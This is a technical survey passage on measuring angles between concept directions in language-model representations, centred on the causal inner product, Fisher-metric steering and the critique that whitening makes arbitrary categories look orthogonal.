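The components that mattered for transfer were neither those with the most variance nor those that contributed most to the original probe's scores, measured as a component's weight times its standard deviation. Weighting by the covariance of the training data therefore did not identify which part of the probe would transfer. Yoo and Skapars did not measure angles between subspaces or, as they note, test whether the model uses the components they found.

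Papers that measure principal angles between concept subspaces mostly use Euclidean ones. *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs* (2026) averages the squared cosines of the principal angles between multi-dimensional probe subspaces for different kinds of meaning, and finds the subspaces largely disjoint apart from an overlap between spatial and ordinal concepts. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) does the same for four-dimensional subspaces that represent a model's persona in different domains. Subspaces for writing style overlapped more across domains than those for persona, so the paper concludes that the raw overlaps are inconclusive and bases its claim on another measurement.

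*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* also models truth as a set of overlapping subspaces, each shared by some of the datasets. It estimates their sizes from probes' transfer AUROC before and after erasing one dataset's truth information, and finds that the largest are shared by three to six datasets. These estimates don't use angles, so they cannot show whether angles predict transfer. Ying and colleagues list probes with more than two classes as untested, and there seems to be no published test of whether canonical correlations between subspaces predict transfer.

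## What is the causal inner product?

The causal inner product is defined to make concepts orthogonal if they can vary independently of each other. Park and colleagues proposed it in 2023, after showing that a model's predictions do not determine which inner product to use. They estimate it from the model's vocabulary alone, using the inverse of the unembedding covariance $\Sigma_U$, whereas the weightings in the last two sections come from how activations vary over some set of inputs. A closely related metric depends on how far a displacement moves the model's predictions, and it can change with the context and the layer.

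### Concepts as pairs of words

Park and colleagues define a concept as a factor of the output that can change while everything else stays the same. They work with binary concepts such as male⇒female, where the arrow sets the sign, so female⇒male has the opposite direction. They specify each concept with a list of counterfactual pairs, which are pairs of words that differ only in that concept, such as "man" and "woman" or "king" and "queen". The method assumes that the word alone determines the value of the concept.

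Two concepts are causally separable if every combination of their values corresponds to a possible output. English⇒French and male⇒female are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English⇒French and English⇒Russian are not, because no word can be both French and Russian. Separability depends only on which combinations are possible, so English⇒French and male⇒female would still be separable if most French text were about men.

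### One concept, two directions

The unembedding vector $\gamma(y)$ of a token is a readout, since its product with the final activation $\lambda$ is the token's score. Park and colleagues call $\bar\gamma_W$ the unembedding representation of a concept $W$ if, for every counterfactual pair, the difference of the two unembedding vectors is a positive multiple of $\bar\gamma_W$. For a pair $(y_0, y_1)$, the softmax formula then gives

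$$\log\frac{P(y_1 \mid \lambda)}{P(y_0 \mid \lambda)} = \lambda^\top\big(\gamma(y_1) - \gamma(y_0)\big) = \alpha\,\lambda^\top\bar\gamma_W , \qquad \alpha > 0 .$$

So $\bar\gamma_W$ works as a linear probe for the concept. A probe trained to detect French on text in which French and male subjects go together may also pick up gender, but $\bar\gamma_W$ comes from word pairs that hold gender fixed.

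The second direction is a displacement $\bar\lambda_W$ that steers the model towards the concept. Park and colleagues define it through pairs of contexts, such as "He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England", that give the target concept different probabilities but give each separable concept the same probability. By the formula above, adding $\bar\lambda_W$ to $\lambda$ changes the log-odds for a separable concept $Z$ in proportion to $\bar\lambda_W^\top\bar\gamma_Z$. This product must be zero for every separable concept, because steering should leave those concepts unchanged. The product of $\bar\lambda_W$ with the concept's own readout $\bar\gamma_W$ must be positive, so that steering makes the target concept more likely.

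A made-up vocabulary of four words, each with two coordinates, shows why the two directions differ. The last two columns list how much each word's score rises when we add $(\tfrac13, 1)$ or $(\tfrac13, -1)$ to the activation.

| Word | Unembedding vector | Rise from adding $(\tfrac13, 1)$ | Rise from adding $(\tfrac13, -1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| king | $(0, 0)$ | 0 | 0 |
| queen | $(3, 1)$ | 2 | 0 |
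| roi | $(3, -1)$ | 0 | 2 |
| reine | $(6, 0)$ | 2 | 2 |

The readout for male⇒female is $(3, 1)$, and the readout for English⇒French is $(3, -1)$. Adding $(\tfrac13, 1)$ raises only the two female words, so it changes gender without changing the language. Adding the gender readout $(3, 1)$ instead raises "queen" by 10 but also "roi" by 8, so it pushes the model towards French almost as strongly as towards female words.

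### Orthogonality turns probes into steering vectors

A causal inner product is any inner product $G$ with

$$\bar\gamma_W^\top\,G\,\bar\gamma_Z = 0$$

for every pair of causally separable concepts. Park and colleagues prove that such an inner product also converts one kind of direction into the other: $G\bar\gamma_W$ points along $\bar\lambda_W$.

The vector $G\bar\gamma_W$ meets both conditions on $\bar\lambda_W$. Its product with $\bar\gamma_W$ is positive because $G$ is positive definite, and the definition of $G$ makes its product with $\bar\gamma_Z$ zero for every $Z$ separable from $W$. Suppose there are $d - 1$ concepts separable from $W$ whose directions, together with $\bar\gamma_W$, form a basis of the $d$-dimensional space. Then only one direction meets both conditions, so $G\bar\gamma_W$ and $\bar\lambda_W$ must be equal up to scale.

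The theorem unifies probing and steering because a single matrix maps every probe direction to its steering direction. In coordinates where $G$ becomes the dot product, the two directions for a concept coincide. A probe's activation pattern is another way to convert the probe into a displacement, but it includes changes in correlated concepts, while the causal conversion is meant to leave the separable concepts unchanged.

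The basis condition is demanding. LLaMA-2-7B, the model in the experiments, has 4,096 dimensions, so each concept needs 4,095 suitable partners.

### Where the formula comes from

One could in principle estimate the directions of thousands of concepts and solve for an inner product that makes the separable ones orthogonal. Park and colleagues consider this infeasible and use a shortcut. If we draw a word uniformly at random from the vocabulary, learning that it is French should tell us little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. They therefore assume that, over such random words, the scores $\bar\lambda_W^\top\gamma$ and $\bar\lambda_Z^\top\gamma$ are uncorrelated whenever $W$ and $Z$ are separable. The four-word vocabulary satisfies this exactly, because its last two columns are uncorrelated. The assumption concerns words drawn from the vocabulary list, and separable concepts may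 well be correlated in running text.

Now take $d$ mutually separable concepts whose directions form a basis, scale each to length one under $G$, and put them in the columns of a matrix $C$. They are orthonormal under $G$, so

$$C^\top G\,C = I, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad G = (C C^\top)^{-1} .$$

This is the same construction that makes any two subspaces orthogonal if they meet only at zero. The steering directions are the columns of $GC$, and the assumption requires the scores along them to have a diagonal covariance matrix, which we write as $D^{-1}$:

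$$D^{-1} = (GC)^\top\,\Sigma_U\,(GC) = C^{-1}\,\Sigma_U\,C^{-\top}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Sigma_U = C\,D^{-1}C^\top .$$

If $D = I$, then $\Sigma_U = CC^\top = G^{-1}$, and the causal inner product of two unembedding directions is

$$\bar\gamma_W^\top\,\Sigma_U^{-1}\,\bar\gamma_Z .$$

In the toy vocabulary, $\Sigma_U = \mathrm{diag}(4.5, 0.5)$. The two concept directions are 36.9° apart under the dot product and 90° apart under $\Sigma_U^{-1}$. Multiplying $(3, 1)$ by $\Sigma_U^{-1}$ gives $(\tfrac23, 2)$, which points along the steering direction $(\tfrac13, 1)$. Angles under $\Sigma_U^{-1}$ don't depend on the choice of coordinates, because an invertible change of coordinates transforms $\Sigma_U$ along with the unembedding vectors.

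Park and colleagues set $D = I$ and say that they have no principle for this choice. A symmetric matrix has $d(d+1)/2$ free entries, and orthogonality among $d$ concepts fixes only $d(d-1)/2$ of them. The remaining $d$ set the relative lengths of the concepts. Changing these lengths changes the angles between mixtures of concepts, while the basis concepts stay perpendicular. In the toy vocabulary, "reine" minus "king" is the sum of the gender and language directions, and "queen" minus "roi" is their difference. These mixtures are perpendicular under $\Sigma_U^{-1}$, which gives gender and language equal length. If the squared length of gender were three times that of language, the angle between the mixtures would be 60°.

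### Activations take the dual matrix

The matrix $\Sigma_U^{-1}$ applies to unembedding vectors and their differences. To compare displacements of the final activation, we need the matching rule for them. If $\bar\lambda_W = \Sigma_U^{-1}\bar\gamma_W$ and $\bar\lambda_Z = \Sigma_U^{-1}\bar\gamma_Z$, then

$$\bar\lambda_W^\top\,\Sigma_U\,\bar\lambda_Z = \bar\gamma_W^\top\,\Sigma_U^{-1}\,\Sigma_U\,\Sigma_U^{-1}\,\bar\gamma_Z = \bar\gamma_W^\top\,\Sigma_U^{-1}\,\bar\gamma_Z .$$

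The inner product for displacements therefore uses $\Sigma_U$, not $\Sigma_U^{-1}$. Using the inverse is an easy mistake, and it can change the measured angles a lot. For example, the steering directions $(\tfrac13, 1)$ and $(\tfrac13, -1)$ are perpendicular under $\Sigma_U$, but the lines through them are only 12.7° apart under $\Sigma_U^{-1}$.

Adding $\delta$ to the final activation changes the score of token $y$ by $\delta^\top\gamma(y)$, so $\delta_1^\top\Sigma_U\,\delta_2$ is the covariance, over the vocabulary, of the score changes that $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ produce. The cosine under $\Sigma_U$ is the correlation between those changes, with every token counted equally. Two displacements are orthogonal under $\Sigma_U$ if the score changes from one do not linearly predict the score changes from the other.

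Activation covariance assigns its matrices the other way round:

| Source of the inner product | Displacement directions | Readout directions |
|---|---|---|
| Activation covariance | $\Sigma^{-1}$ | $\Sigma$ |
| Unembedding covariance | $\Sigma_U$ | $\Sigma_U^{-1}$ |

The two rows give the same angles at the final layer only if $\Sigma_U$ is proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}$, which would mean that the unembedding vectors vary most in the directions where activations vary least. The derivation doesn't require this, so the causal and Mahalanobis angles between the same two vectors can differ.

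### The LLaMA-2 experiments

Park and colleagues tested the proposal on LLaMA-2-7B, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, using 27 concepts. Twenty-two are relations from a standard set of word analogies, such as verb⇒past tense, noun⇒plural and country⇒capital. Four are pairs of languages, and the last is frequent⇒infrequent, with pairs such as "bad" and "terrible". Each concept had between 4 and 63 word pairs. They estimated each concept's direction as the average difference between the unembedding vectors of the two words in each pair.

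They first checked that such directions exist. For each pair, they computed the concept direction from the other pairs only, then projected the pair's own difference onto it. They did the same with the differences between 100,000 random pairs of words. For every concept except thing⇒part, which has pairs such as "bus" and "seats", the counterfactual pairs aligned with the direction much better than the random pairs did.

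They then plotted the size of the inner product between each pair of concepts as a heatmap. Under $\Sigma_U^{-1}$, most pairs were nearly orthogonal. The exceptions mostly formed blocks of related concepts, such as the ten verb-form concepts and the four language concepts. Capitalisation overlapped somewhat with every language pair except French⇒Spanish. Park and colleagues suggest that this reflects spelling rules, since German capitalises all nouns, while French and Spanish have similar rules.

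The Euclidean inner product did better than they expected. In LLaMA-2, most of the separable concepts were also nearly orthogonal under the dot product, and the differences were in particular rows of the heatmap:

- Frequent⇒infrequent had large Euclidean inner products with many concepts from which it is separable. Under $\Sigma_U^{-1}$ these were much smaller.
- English⇒French had small Euclidean inner products with the other language concepts. Under $\Sigma_U^{-1}$ it overlapped strongly with French⇒German and French⇒Spanish, which also involve French, and was almost orthogonal to German⇒Spanish, which doesn't.

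The causal inner product thus removed some overlaps between unrelated concepts and restored some between related ones. The two inner products differed much more in Gemma-2B, the second model they tried, where the Euclidean heatmap no longer reflected meaning but the causal one still did. They suggest that initialisation or some implicit effect of training gives LLaMA-2 a nearly isotropic unembedding covariance. Gemma uses the same vectors for its input embeddings and its unembeddings, which may make the origin of that space meaningful and so affect the angles.

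This comparison relies on reading heatmaps, with no score for how well each inner product separates the concepts. It also covers only 27 concepts, while the theory needs thousands to fill the space. The next section discusses whether whitening would produce similar right angles for arbitrary groups of words.

Park and colleagues took the dot product of the French⇒Spanish direction with the final activations for random passages of French and Spanish Wikipedia, and the scores separated the languages. The male⇒female direction did not predict the language. To steer the model, they converted each direction with $\bar\lambda_W = \Sigma_U^{-1}\bar\gamma_W$ and added the result to the activations for 15 prompts whose most likely next word was "king". The male⇒female vector raised the log-odds of "queen" against "king" without changing those of "King" against "king". The French⇒Spanish vector changed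 neither. After "Long live the", a large enough multiple of the male⇒female vector made "queen" the most likely word and dropped "king" from the top five. After "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", it made "woman" the most likely word.

They also checked the assumption behind the formula. Over all 32,000 tokens, the scores along the steering directions for male⇒female and English⇒French were uncorrelated, while those for two verb-form concepts were correlated. This adds no evidence to the heatmap, because the covariance of those scores is

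$$\bar\gamma_W^\top\Sigma_U^{-1}\,\Sigma_U\,\Sigma_U^{-1}\bar\gamma_Z = \bar\gamma_W^\top\Sigma_U^{-1}\bar\gamma_Z,$$

which is the heatmap entry for the same two concepts.

### Categories and hierarchies

Many concepts have no natural opposite. For example, there is no list of word pairs that differ only in whether they refer to an animal. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) extend the theory to such features. They first whiten the unembedding vectors with $\Sigma_U^{-1/2}$, so that the dot product in the new coordinates is the causal inner product. They then define a feature such as "is an animal" by the set of all tokens that have it.

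The definition of a steering direction now needs an extra condition. Adding the "animal" vector should raise the probability of an animal word without changing the odds of a mammal against a bird. Every animal word must therefore have the same inner product with the direction, or steering would also favour "dog" over "cat". With a suitable choice of origin, every other word has an inner product of zero. The value shared by the animal words gives the feature a natural length, making it a vector rather than just a direction.

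Suppose, for example, that after whitening all mammal words lie at $(2, 2)$, all bird words at $(2, -2)$ and all other words at the origin, and that mammals and birds are the only animals. The vectors for the three features are

$$\ell_{\text{animal}} = (2, 0), \qquad \ell_{\text{mammal}} = (2, 2), \qquad \ell_{\text{bird}} = (2, -2) .$$

The main theorem, called hierarchical orthogonality, has several parts, all of which hold in this example:

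- The vector for a broad feature is orthogonal to the step from it to a narrower one. Here $\ell_{\text{mammal}} - \ell_{\text{animal}} = (0, 2)$ is orthogonal to $\ell_{\text{animal}}$.
- The vector for a broad feature is orthogonal to any contrast between narrower features inside it, such as $\ell_{\text{bird}} - \ell_{\text{mammal}} = (0, -4)$.
- A contrast between two broad features, such as animal and plant, is orthogonal to contrasts inside either of them.
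- Successive steps down a hierarchy, such as from animal to mammal and from mammal to dog, are orthogonal to each other.

The first part of the theorem gives $\ell_{\text{animal}}^\top\ell_{\text{mammal}} = \|\ell_{\text{animal}}\|^2$, so the cosine between the two vectors is the ratio of their lengths. In the example the cosine is 0.71, so the broad and narrow features are 45° apart, not orthogonal. The measured angle between "animal" and "mammal" is 45° if "mammal" means the whole vector and 90° if it means the step from "animal" to "mammal". The whole vectors, unlike their differences, also depend on where the origin lies.

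A category with several values spans a subspace. Park, Choe and colleagues prove that, if the model can produce any distribution over $k$ mutually exclusive values, the vectors for those values form a simplex, which generalises a triangle to $k$ corners. The vectors for mammal, bird and fish form a triangle, and the contrasts between them span a plane. By the theorem, the vector for "animal" is perpendicular to that plane. If animal, plant and food are the values of a broader category, their contrasts span a second plane, and both principal angles between the two planes are 90° under the causal inner product.

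They tested these predictions on Gemma-2B with 957 features from WordNet, a database that arranges English words into a hierarchy of meanings. Each feature had at least 50 words in the model's vocabulary. They estimated its vector from 80% of those words with a variant of linear discriminant analysis, using Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage because there were far fewer words than dimensions. The projections of the held-out words were close to the length the theory predicts. The WordNet hierarchy was visible in the cosines between feature vectors, and the vector from a parent feature to its child was nearly orthogonal to the vector from the grandparent to the parent. The published version (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) added LLaMA-3.

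Later work disputes the cause of this pattern. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that the same orthogonality appears almost everywhere, even where it should not. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) attributes hierarchical geometry to how often words appear near one another.

### Single tokens and the final layer

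The causal inner product has a narrow scope because the formal definitions need counterfactual words and the experiments need each word to be a single token. LLaMA-2 splits "princess" into "prin" and "cess", so "princess" has no unembedding vector. Single tokens can also be ambiguous. The French words "bas" and "est" are also fragments of English words such as "basalt" and "estuary", and Park and colleagues describe this ambiguity as a considerable source of noise. The single-token restriction also applies to WordNet features. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out that it rules out hierarchies with names such as Babe Ruth, a baseball player, and studies such entities across the intermediate layers instead.

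The causal inner product is also derived only for the final layer, because the derivation relies on unembedding vectors being applied directly to the final activation. Earlier activations pass through more layers first, so $\Sigma_U$ need not describe how the model uses them. Most steering experiments and many probing experiments use middle layers, and Park and colleagues leave the extension to those layers as an open problem in both papers.

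In *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, Nguyen and Leng (2025) try to remove both restrictions. They note that truthfulness has no counterfactual tokens, since no single word in "The earth is flat" makes the sentence false. Even a good pair can be ambiguous. "King" and "queen" differ in gender, but also in their first letter and their rank in a deck of cards. Averaging over many pairs, as Park and colleagues do, should reduce this ambiguity.

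Their framework replaces word pairs with pairs of prompts. It works in these steps:

1. Record activations for prompts with the concept and without it, and take the differences $\tilde\lambda_1, \dots, \tilde\lambda_k$.
2. Map each difference into an assumed canonical space with a matrix $\Psi$, and scale the result to length one.
3. Treat the unit vectors as samples from a von Mises–Fisher distribution, which is roughly a bell curve on the surface of a sphere. Its density at a unit vector $x$ is proportional to $e^{\kappa\,\mu^\top x}$, where $\mu$ is the mean direction and $\kappa$ here is the concentration around it.
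4. Estimate $\mu$ by maximum likelihood, which gives the direction of the sum of the unit vectors, and map it back with $\Psi^{-1}$.

The last step cancels the first mapping, so the concept direction in activation space is

$$\hat\lambda \;\propto\; \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{\tilde\lambda_i}{\|\Psi\tilde\lambda_i\|} .$$

They try $\Psi = I$, the Euclidean choice, and $\Psi = \Sigma_U^{1/2}$, which measures lengths by the causal inner product for displacements. In the formula, $\Psi$ only changes how much each pair of prompts counts. If all differences were equally long under $\Psi$, the result would be the ordinary difference of means.

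In LLaMA-2 chat models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, the two choices gave very similar directions for truthfulness and for utility, meaning how pleasant a described situation is. Nguyen and Leng attribute this to the singular values of the centred unembedding matrix, which lie in a narrow range once the top and bottom 1% are left out. This narrow range also helps explain why Euclidean angles between concepts were close to causal ones in LLaMA-2, because the bound from the second section allows angles to change only a little when the condition number of $\Sigma_U$ is small. The omitted values could still matter, because 1% of 4,096 dimensions is about 40 directions at each end.

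Their method for finding a truthfulness direction averaged 62.3% accuracy on TruthfulQA across three model sizes, compared with 60.7% for principal components. This supports averaging normalised differences, but it doesn't test the causal inner product, because the baseline differs in more than its geometry. Similar estimates under both choices of $\Psi$ don't imply similar angles. A researcher who has found two concept directions must still choose an inner product to compare them.

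### Measuring displacements by the change in predictions

A second route to an inner product is the context-dependent one introduced earlier, which measures a small displacement $\delta$ of the final activation by how far it moves the next-token distribution. Its formula follows from the softmax. Write $A(\lambda) = \log\sum_y \exp(\lambda^\top\gamma(y))$ for the logarithm of the softmax denominator. For any token $y$,

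$$\log P_\lambda(y) - \log P_{\lambda+\delta}(y) = A(\lambda+\delta) - A(\lambda) - \delta^\top\gamma(y) .$$

Averaging over tokens drawn from $P_\lambda$ gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P_\lambda \,\|\, P_{\lambda+\delta}) = A(\lambda+\delta) - A(\lambda) - \delta^\top\,\mathbb{E}[\gamma \mid \lambda] .$$

The gradient of $A$ is $\mathbb{E}[\gamma \mid \lambda]$, so the first-order terms cancel. The matrix of second derivatives is the covariance of the unembedding vectors under the model's own next-token distribution, $\Sigma_p = \mathrm{Cov}[\gamma \mid \lambda]$. For small $\delta$, therefore,

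$$\mathrm{KL}(P_\lambda \,\|\, P_{\lambda+\delta}) \approx \tfrac12\,\delta^\top\,\Sigma_p\,\delta = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim P_\lambda}\big(\delta^\top\gamma(y)\big) .$$

This is the Fisher information metric, and the divergence is half the variance of the score changes. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) uses the same quantity as the penalty on a steering vector, but warns that the approximation is local and gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true divergence.

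If the model gave every token the same probability, $\Sigma_p$ would equal $\Sigma_U$, so the causal inner product for displacements is the Fisher metric of a context with uniform predictions. Real predictions usually concentrate on a few tokens, and the angle under $\Sigma_p$ depends on the predicted probabilities. The table shows this angle between the two steering directions from the four-word vocabulary, for three made-up contexts.

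| Probabilities of king, queen, roi, reine | Correlation of score changes | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0 | 90° |
| 0.4, 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 | 0.6 | 53.1° |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | undefined | undefined |

In the second context, French words are mostly female and English words mostly male, so raising French words largely raises female words too. In the third, the French direction has zero length because it changes the scores of both available words by the same amount.

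Averaging $\Sigma_p$ over contexts doesn't recover $\Sigma_U$ either. By the law of total covariance, the average equals the covariance of unembedding vectors under the model's average next-token distribution, minus the covariance across contexts of the mean vectors $\mathbb{E}[\gamma \mid \lambda]$. The average metric therefore leaves out distinctions that the context has already settled, and it gives common tokens more weight than rare ones, while the causal inner product weights all tokens equally.

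### Fisher steering at the final layer

Suppose we want to raise a probe's score by a fixed amount $\rho$ while changing the predictions as little as possible. With a probe $\beta$, we minimise $\tfrac12\delta^\top\Sigma_p\,\delta$ subject to $\beta^\top\delta = \rho$. The solution is

$$\delta \propto \Sigma_p^{-1}\beta ,$$

which is the causal conversion $\Sigma_U^{-1}\bar\gamma_W$ with the model's actual distribution in place of the uniform one. The method of Park, Nief and colleagues for steering Gemma-3-4B and MetaCLIP-2, described earlier, follows this rule in small steps. They also prove a version for large changes. Among all activations that give the probe a required value, the one whose predictions diverge least from the original comes from adding a multiple of $\beta$ to the mean unembedding vector $\mathbb{E}[\gamma \mid \lambda]$, not to the activation. If the concept's probability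 also separates cleanly from everything else in the distribution, this choice best preserves the rest.

Park and Veitch, who worked on both papers, give a reason in the later one for moving beyond the causal inner product. The earlier guarantee concerns log-odds between particular words, and constant log-odds don't imply constant probabilities. Suppose a model gives "king" a probability of 0.45, "queen" 0.05 and "friend" 0.5. Steering multiplies the odds of "queen" against "king" by 81 and leaves the scores of "king" and "friend" unchanged. The probabilities become 0.09 for "king", 0.81 for "queen" and 0.10 for "friend". The odds of "friend" against "king" haven't changed, but the probability of "friend" has fallen by four fifths.

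### Carrying the metric back to earlier layers

The Fisher metric extends to intermediate layers in a way that $\Sigma_U$ does not. A small displacement $\delta h$ of the activation at some layer moves the final activation by approximately $J\,\delta h$, where $J$ is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the final activation with respect to the earlier one. Substituting this into the formula for the divergence gives

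$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac12\,\delta h^\top G\,\delta h, \qquad G = J^\top\,\Sigma_p\,J .$$

The matrix $G$ is the pullback Fisher metric. The cosine between two displacements under $G$ is the correlation, weighted by the model's probabilities, between the changes in token scores they cause through the remaining layers. *A Markov Categorical Framework for Language Modeling* (2025) and *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) derive Fisher metrics on hidden states in the same way. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) applies the pullback to several model families, including the non-transformers Mamba and RWKV.

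In *FishBack*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) run the best test of whether the metric improves on the dot product. They take a probe $\beta$ on the final activation, carry it back to an earlier layer as $q = J^\top\beta$, and steer along $G^{+}q$, where $G^{+}$ is the pseudo-inverse. They recompute the direction as the activation moves. With $G = I$, the rule reduces to adding $q$, so they can change only the inner product.

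They computed $G$ exactly in GPT-2 Small and approximated its effect in Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, where forming the Jacobian would take too much computation. The concepts were three changes of verb form, such as "run" to "running", in sentences from web text. They steered with each method until the target form reached the same probability, then compared how far the rest of the distribution had moved. The table gives the Euclidean version's side effect divided by the Fisher version's.

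| Model and layers | Median ratio | Middle half of cases | Share of cases in which Fisher did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, layers 3 to 11 | 1.30 | 1.03 to 1.82 | 80% |
| Llama-3-8B, layers 8 and 16 | 1.79 | 0.90 to 5.13 | 70% |
| Qwen3-8B, layers 6 and 18 | 2.45 | 1.38 to 4.84 | 87% |

The Fisher metric usually gives smaller side effects than the Euclidean version, but the Euclidean version does better in 13 to 30% of cases. The gain over adding the mean activation difference, a common steering method, was similar, with median ratios from 1.42 to 2.22. The comparison for the two larger models leaves out their deepest layers, and all three concepts concern single tokens, so the evidence is nearly as narrow as for the original causal inner product.

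These experiments are good evidence that $G$ is better than the dot product for turning a readout into a displacement, but they are less direct evidence about angles. Orthogonality under $G$ means that two displacements change the next-token scores in uncorrelated ways in one context, which isn't the same as the model processing the two concepts separately.

The metric also has practical problems for measuring angles. It is only positive semidefinite, because a displacement that doesn't affect the next token has zero length. A concept that mainly affects later tokens would therefore have almost no length. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* addresses this at the final layer by summing penalties over the whole sequence, with each Fisher matrix averaged over text from the unsteered model.

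Inverting $G$ requires a ridge, as inverting $\Sigma$ did. Wang and colleagues scale theirs to the spectrum of $G$, so the units of the activations don't affect the result, but the ridge still introduces some bias. Computing angles between displacements under $G$ itself requires no inverse, only the score changes that each displacement causes. A researcher can estimate these by adding a small multiple of the displacement to the activations and running the model.

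## Does the causal inner product reveal structure or create it?

The causal inner product partly reveals structure and partly creates it. Whitening by the unembedding covariance makes almost all pairs of token vectors nearly perpendicular, whatever the model has learned. A cosine near zero under $\Sigma_U^{-1}$ is therefore weak evidence that two concepts can vary independently. But whitening cannot make every pair perpendicular, and the pairs that still overlap carry information about the model.

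### Orthogonality among nonsense categories

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues raised this objection in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a December 2024 post that also appeared in the ICLR 2025 blog track. They reran the code Park and colleagues released for Gemma-2B, with the same settings, on categories that should not have the geometry of a real hierarchy.

They began with emotion words, which ChatGPT sorted under six headings, including joy and sadness. They expected joyful words to have negative scores along the sadness direction, because the two emotions are opposites. The scores clustered around zero instead, and the plot looked much like the one for animals. They then made five categories of about 100 unrelated objects each, one of which contained "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine", and found the same orthogonality. When they replaced the trained unembedding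 matrix with a random, untrained one, the animal categories were still orthogonal in the same way.

The category vectors also formed a simplex in each case. This was expected, because any five vectors are the corners of a simplex unless they lie in a common three-dimensional affine subspace, which almost never happens in 2,048 dimensions.

These comparisons rely on plots, and a commenter pointed out that the words in each plot were also used to compute the directions that define its axes, so they were almost certain to score high. We can roughly estimate this effect in whitened coordinates, where the vocabulary has variance 1 in every direction and the average squared length of a token vector is $d$. If we average $N$ unrelated token vectors, each of them scores about $\sqrt{d/N}$ along the direction of the average. For 100 unrelated words in Gemma-2B's 2,048 dimensions, this is about 4.5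 standard deviations, while an unrelated word left out of the average would score about 0.

A nonsense category therefore looks real if we test it on the words that define it, but not on new words.

### Why whitening makes tokens orthogonal

Golechha and colleagues prove that whitening makes all token vectors orthogonal when there are no more tokens than dimensions. Suppose there are exactly as many tokens as dimensions, $n = d$, and put the unembedding vectors in the columns of an invertible matrix $\Gamma$. Leaving out the subtraction of the mean for now, their second-moment matrix is $M = \Gamma\Gamma^\top/n$. The inner products under $M^{-1}$ are then

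$$\Gamma^\top M^{-1}\,\Gamma = n\,\Gamma^\top\,\Gamma^{-\top}\,\Gamma^{-1}\,\Gamma = n I .$$

The off-diagonal entries are zero, so every token vector is perpendicular to every other. The same construction makes any two subspaces orthogonal if they meet only at zero, and here it is applied to the whole vocabulary. If there are fewer tokens than dimensions, the argument works inside the subspace the tokens span.

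The causal inner product uses the covariance, which subtracts the mean. The $n$ vectors then sum to zero, and whitening turns them into the corners of a regular simplex, with a cosine of $-1/(n-1)$ between any two. The differences between tokens have the same inner products as before, so a contrast such as "queen" minus "king" is still perpendicular to every contrast that shares no token with it.

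Golechha and colleagues use six tokens, the letters a to f, to show what this means for hierarchies. Call a, b and c "bleggs" and the other letters "rubes". Among the bleggs, call a "lant", b "nant" and c "blip". After whitening without centring, and scaling each token to length one, the six tokens are the six coordinate axes. The vectors for three of the categories are

$$\begin{aligned}
\ell_{\text{blegg}} &= (\tfrac13, \tfrac13, \tfrac13, 0, 0, 0), \\
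\ell_{\text{lant}} &= (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), \\
\ell_{\text{nant}} &= (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0).
\end{aligned}$$

The step from "blegg" to "lant" is $(\tfrac23, -\tfrac13, -\tfrac13, 0, 0, 0)$, and its inner product with $\ell_{\text{blegg}}$ is $\tfrac29 - \tfrac19 - \tfrac19 = 0$. The contrast between "lant" and "nant" is also perpendicular to $\ell_{\text{blegg}}$. Hierarchical orthogonality predicts the same relations for animals, mammals and birds, but the categories here are meaningless. The relations would hold for any other consistent way of sorting the letters, and for any unembedding matrix of full rank.

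Real models have far more tokens than dimensions, so whitening cannot make all the token vectors orthogonal. LLaMA-2-7B, for example, has 32,000 tokens in 4,096 dimensions. For this case, Golechha and colleagues base their argument on the fact that most pairs of random vectors in high dimensions are almost perpendicular.

Whitened token vectors are not random, but a sum over all pairs gives the same result without that assumption. Let $g_1, \dots, g_n$ be the whitened vectors, so that the average of $g_i g_i^\top$ is the identity matrix. Then

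$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} (g_i^\top g_j)^2 = \mathrm{tr}(I^2) = d, \qquad \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \|g_i\|^2 = \mathrm{tr}(I) = d .$$

Dividing the first average by the square of the second gives $1/d$. This is the chance level for isotropic vectors and the smallest value any inner product can produce for a vocabulary.

The sum includes the pairing of each token with itself. If all the whitened vectors are equally long, removing those pairs leaves an average squared cosine of

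$$\frac{n - d}{d\,(n-1)} .$$

This is zero when $n = d$, which matches the exact case. For LLaMA-2 it is about 0.00021 regardless of training, so a typical cosine is about 0.015 and a typical angle is within one degree of 90°.

The formula limits the average squared cosine across pairs, but individual pairs can still have large cosines. In LLaMA-2, the squared cosines between one token and all the others add up to about 6.8 on average, so a token could have a cosine of 0.5 with 27 others and be perpendicular to the rest. Whitening fixes the total overlap, but the model determines which tokens overlap. Evidence about the model must therefore come from differences between pairs, for example between pairs of concepts that share a meaning and pairs that don't.

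### The reply from the original authors

*The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, an earlier and shorter version of the critics' argument, summarises an email exchange with Park and colleagues in its discussion. Park and colleagues argued that joy and sadness are causally separable and that some contexts should make both kinds of word more likely, so their directions should not be expected to be opposite. They also shared new WordNet results with better controls.

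The theory supports them on the emotion words. Steering towards joy should not change the odds of "grief" against "table", so both should score zero along the joy direction, like every other word that isn't joyful. A sentence such as "At her daughter's wedding she felt a mixture of" could also raise the probability of both joyful and sad words. The claim that joy and sadness are separable is more doubtful, because the formal definition requires some word to be both joyful and sad, and few are.

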